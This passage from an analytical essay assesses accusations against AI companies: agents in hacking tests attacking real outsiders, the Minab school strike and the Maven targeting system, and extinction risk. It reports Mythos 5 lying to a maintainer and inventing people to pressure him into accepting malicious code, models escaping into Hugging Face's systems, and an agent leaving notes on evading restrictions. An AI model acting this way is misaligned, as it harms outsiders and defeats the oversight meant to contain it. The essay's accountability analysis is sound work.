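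The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found no resulting harm.

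Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman in August about the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), accuses OpenAI of unleashing a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and tells the company to stop such tests until it can show it can run them responsibly.

Testing a model's ability to hack is not wrong in itself, because a company that never did it would release models without knowing how well they can hack. The attorneys general seem to accept this, since they would let the tests resume under proper control.

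OpenAI's failure to contain its models is a better target for outrage, because OpenAI built the environment and chose to run the test in it. The attorneys general, citing press reports, say it had been warned: an agent had earlier left notes on how to get around the company's restrictions, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in other tests. If managers knew about this, they can't say the danger was unforeseeable. The attorneys general also say OpenAI didn't know its models had escaped until Hugging Face reported the intrusion. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, though Hugging Face had already begun to contain it by the time the two companies spoke. The dispute matters because failing to notice an escape for days is a separate fault from allowing it.

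AISI deserves some blame as the tester. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, nobody was watching the runs live, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI admits it didn't reconsider the risk "quickly enough" as models improved. This is harder to excuse because its agents misbehaved between July 25 and 28, several days after OpenAI's announcement and after Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests on July 23. In AISI's favor, it shut everything down within about an hour of the alert and published an account a week later.

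Leaving internet access on doesn't explain why Mythos 5 lied to a stranger. Anthropic at first described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in how its models behave, but it withdrew that view in a later assessment. It found that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When it recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. AISI reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

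If a model can't deserve blame, the company that trained it is responsible for its behavior. Anthropic had seen milder versions of this behavior in earlier models, and its pre-release checks missed how bad it had become. So Anthropic is to blame for the model's behavior in AISI's test, and AISI is to blame for giving the model the opportunity. Either could have prevented the incident alone, so neither's fault reduces the other's.

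The disclosures themselves don't deserve anger. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Punishing it for speaking up would give other companies a reason not to look for similar incidents. It is fair to criticize Anthropic's first account as too favorable to its models, but the company corrected that account in public and agreed to an outside investigation.

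OpenAI had another failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and it no longer gives models live internet access during this training. This incident seems to have been less serious than the one in July, but by then OpenAI had no excuse for being surprised. The pause counts in its favor because it was costly.

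Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the companies may have broken no European law, but OpenAI still had no right to experiment on Hugging Face's computers.

The charge passes the tests against OpenAI and, in smaller forms, against Anthropic and AISI. The head of Hugging Face has praised OpenAI for its help since the break-in, so outsiders have reason to keep their anger in proportion. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is investigating the incidents at both companies. The charge would be much more serious if evidence showed that managers ignored specific warnings, but evidence that the warnings never reached them would shift some of the blame to how the company was organized.

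### The school strike in Minab

A strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system that grew out of the project Google employees protested in 2018. Palantir now supplies Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike.

Newsweek blamed AI in the title of a November article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

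Nobody outside the investigation can say yet whether AI contributed to these deaths. But people can work out in advance what each possible finding would mean, which makes it harder to just blame whoever they already dislike.

| If investigators find that | The military's blame | AI companies' blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers relied on an old record, and the software only displayed it | Nearly all | Little, beyond having agreed to supply the system |
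| The software put the school on a target list despite newer information | Large, for not checking | Large for Palantir, if reasonable testing would have revealed the fault |
| Claude misread or misreported the intelligence | Large, for not checking | Large for Anthropic, if it could have foreseen such errors |
| Officers approved targets too quickly to check any of them | Nearly all | Some, if a company encouraged them to trust the system without checking |

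The military deserves a large share of the blame in every row, assuming that it carried out the strike and that officers approved it. Speed is not much of an excuse. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work. A military able to strike that many targets in a day could also do the checks in a day, by keeping seven posts staffed around the clock.

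Anthropic's share is much less certain. It agreed in 2024 to supply Claude to American defense agencies through Palantir, so it could foresee that soldiers would use Claude. It also asked the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons, but the government refused any restrictions. The request counts in Anthropic's favor, though such a promise might not have prevented this strike if a human approved it.

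Amodei may have had no access to military records, so his ignorance could be honest. But a company that supplies a military should arrange to find out when its product may have contributed to civilian deaths. If Anthropic never asked for such an arrangement, it deserves criticism even if Claude had no part in the strike.

The charge against the AI companies is still unproven. People can be as angry as the deaths deserve without deciding what Claude did, and they have good reason to be angry with the Pentagon, which has published nothing almost nine months after the war began. A record of what the system recommended, what information it had and who approved the target would settle most of the dispute.

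### Building what could kill everyone

The facts can't clearly confirm or refute the charge that companies impose a risk of extinction on everybody, because nobody has measured the risk. The evidence on knowledge is stronger. After Jacob Coxon resigned, senior colleagues publicly agreed with him, so at least some people at Anthropic know what they may be helping to cause.

The July incidents add evidence that was not in Coxon's posts. Anthropic says its audits before release "did not warn us" that Mythos 5 was so badly misaligned. The harm was limited because the model stuck to its narrow task. If a company can miss this in a model it has released, it has little reason to be confident that it would catch something worse in a far more powerful one. Anthropic itself cites the difficulty of testing as a reason to slow the development of advanced AI.

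Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things" doesn't justify risking human extinction. A society can accept a product that hurts some people if it can compensate them and improve the product, but neither would be possible if everyone died.

The charge is strongest against leaders who think the danger is serious but can't show that their participation makes a disaster less likely. It fails against staff who make no decisions about the risk, such as an accountant at OpenAI.

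Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October that "AI doomers" who work on AI ought to stop, according to Fortune. He has a good point about consistency, but Nvidia sells chips to the companies that employ these workers, so if they are right about the danger, he is involved in it too. That weakens his standing to criticize them, but not anyone else's.

Strong evidence that the risk is tiny would defeat the charge. An agreement between the companies to slow down, which outsiders could verify, would remove much of it, because no company could say that its rivals forced it to hurry. Until something like that happens, the charge passes the tests when made against leaders who believe in the danger.

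### The verdicts together

| Accusation | Verdict | Who deserves the anger | What could change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI wastes scarce water | Fails | Nobody | Much higher, well-supported figures for each query |
| A data center strains a dry area's water supply | Passes in some places | The company that chose the site and cooling system, and the officials who approved it | Meter readings for the building |
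| Companies used pirated books | Passes, reduced by Anthropic's settlement | The companies that did it | Payment by the others |
| Companies trained on lawfully obtained work without consent | Open | Companies whose models replace the people they learned from | Evidence of lost income, proof of consent or a ruling in the OpenAI case |
| ChatGPT harmed vulnerable users | Narrow form probably passes, wider forms unproven | OpenAI, and Altman only if records show what he decided | Internal test results and conversation logs |
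| AI agents attacked outsiders during tests | Passes | OpenAI most, then Anthropic and AISI | METR's findings and records of earlier warnings |
| AI shares the blame for Minab | Unproven | The military, if the reports are right | The Pentagon's findings and the system's records |
| Companies build what they think could kill everyone | Passes | Leaders who believe it and can't show that they reduce the risk | Strong evidence that the risk is tiny, or a verified agreement to slow down |

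Each of these accusations describes something that would be wrong if it were true, so none is just a reaction to something strange. They hold up better when they name a company and a decision than when they blame "AI". The accusation about water fails against a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but it can pass against a company that chose to build in a dry county. OpenAI fares worst on the accusations about chatbots and escaped agents.

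In most of the cases, the accused company or the government also holds the facts that would settle the accusation, such as meter readings, test results, conversation logs and military records. Outsiders therefore have some excuse for getting a figure wrong. Companies could correct many of these errors by publishing their records, and some would look better if they did. A company that has the records but refuses to publish them gives people a reason to be angry about the refusal, whatever the records show.
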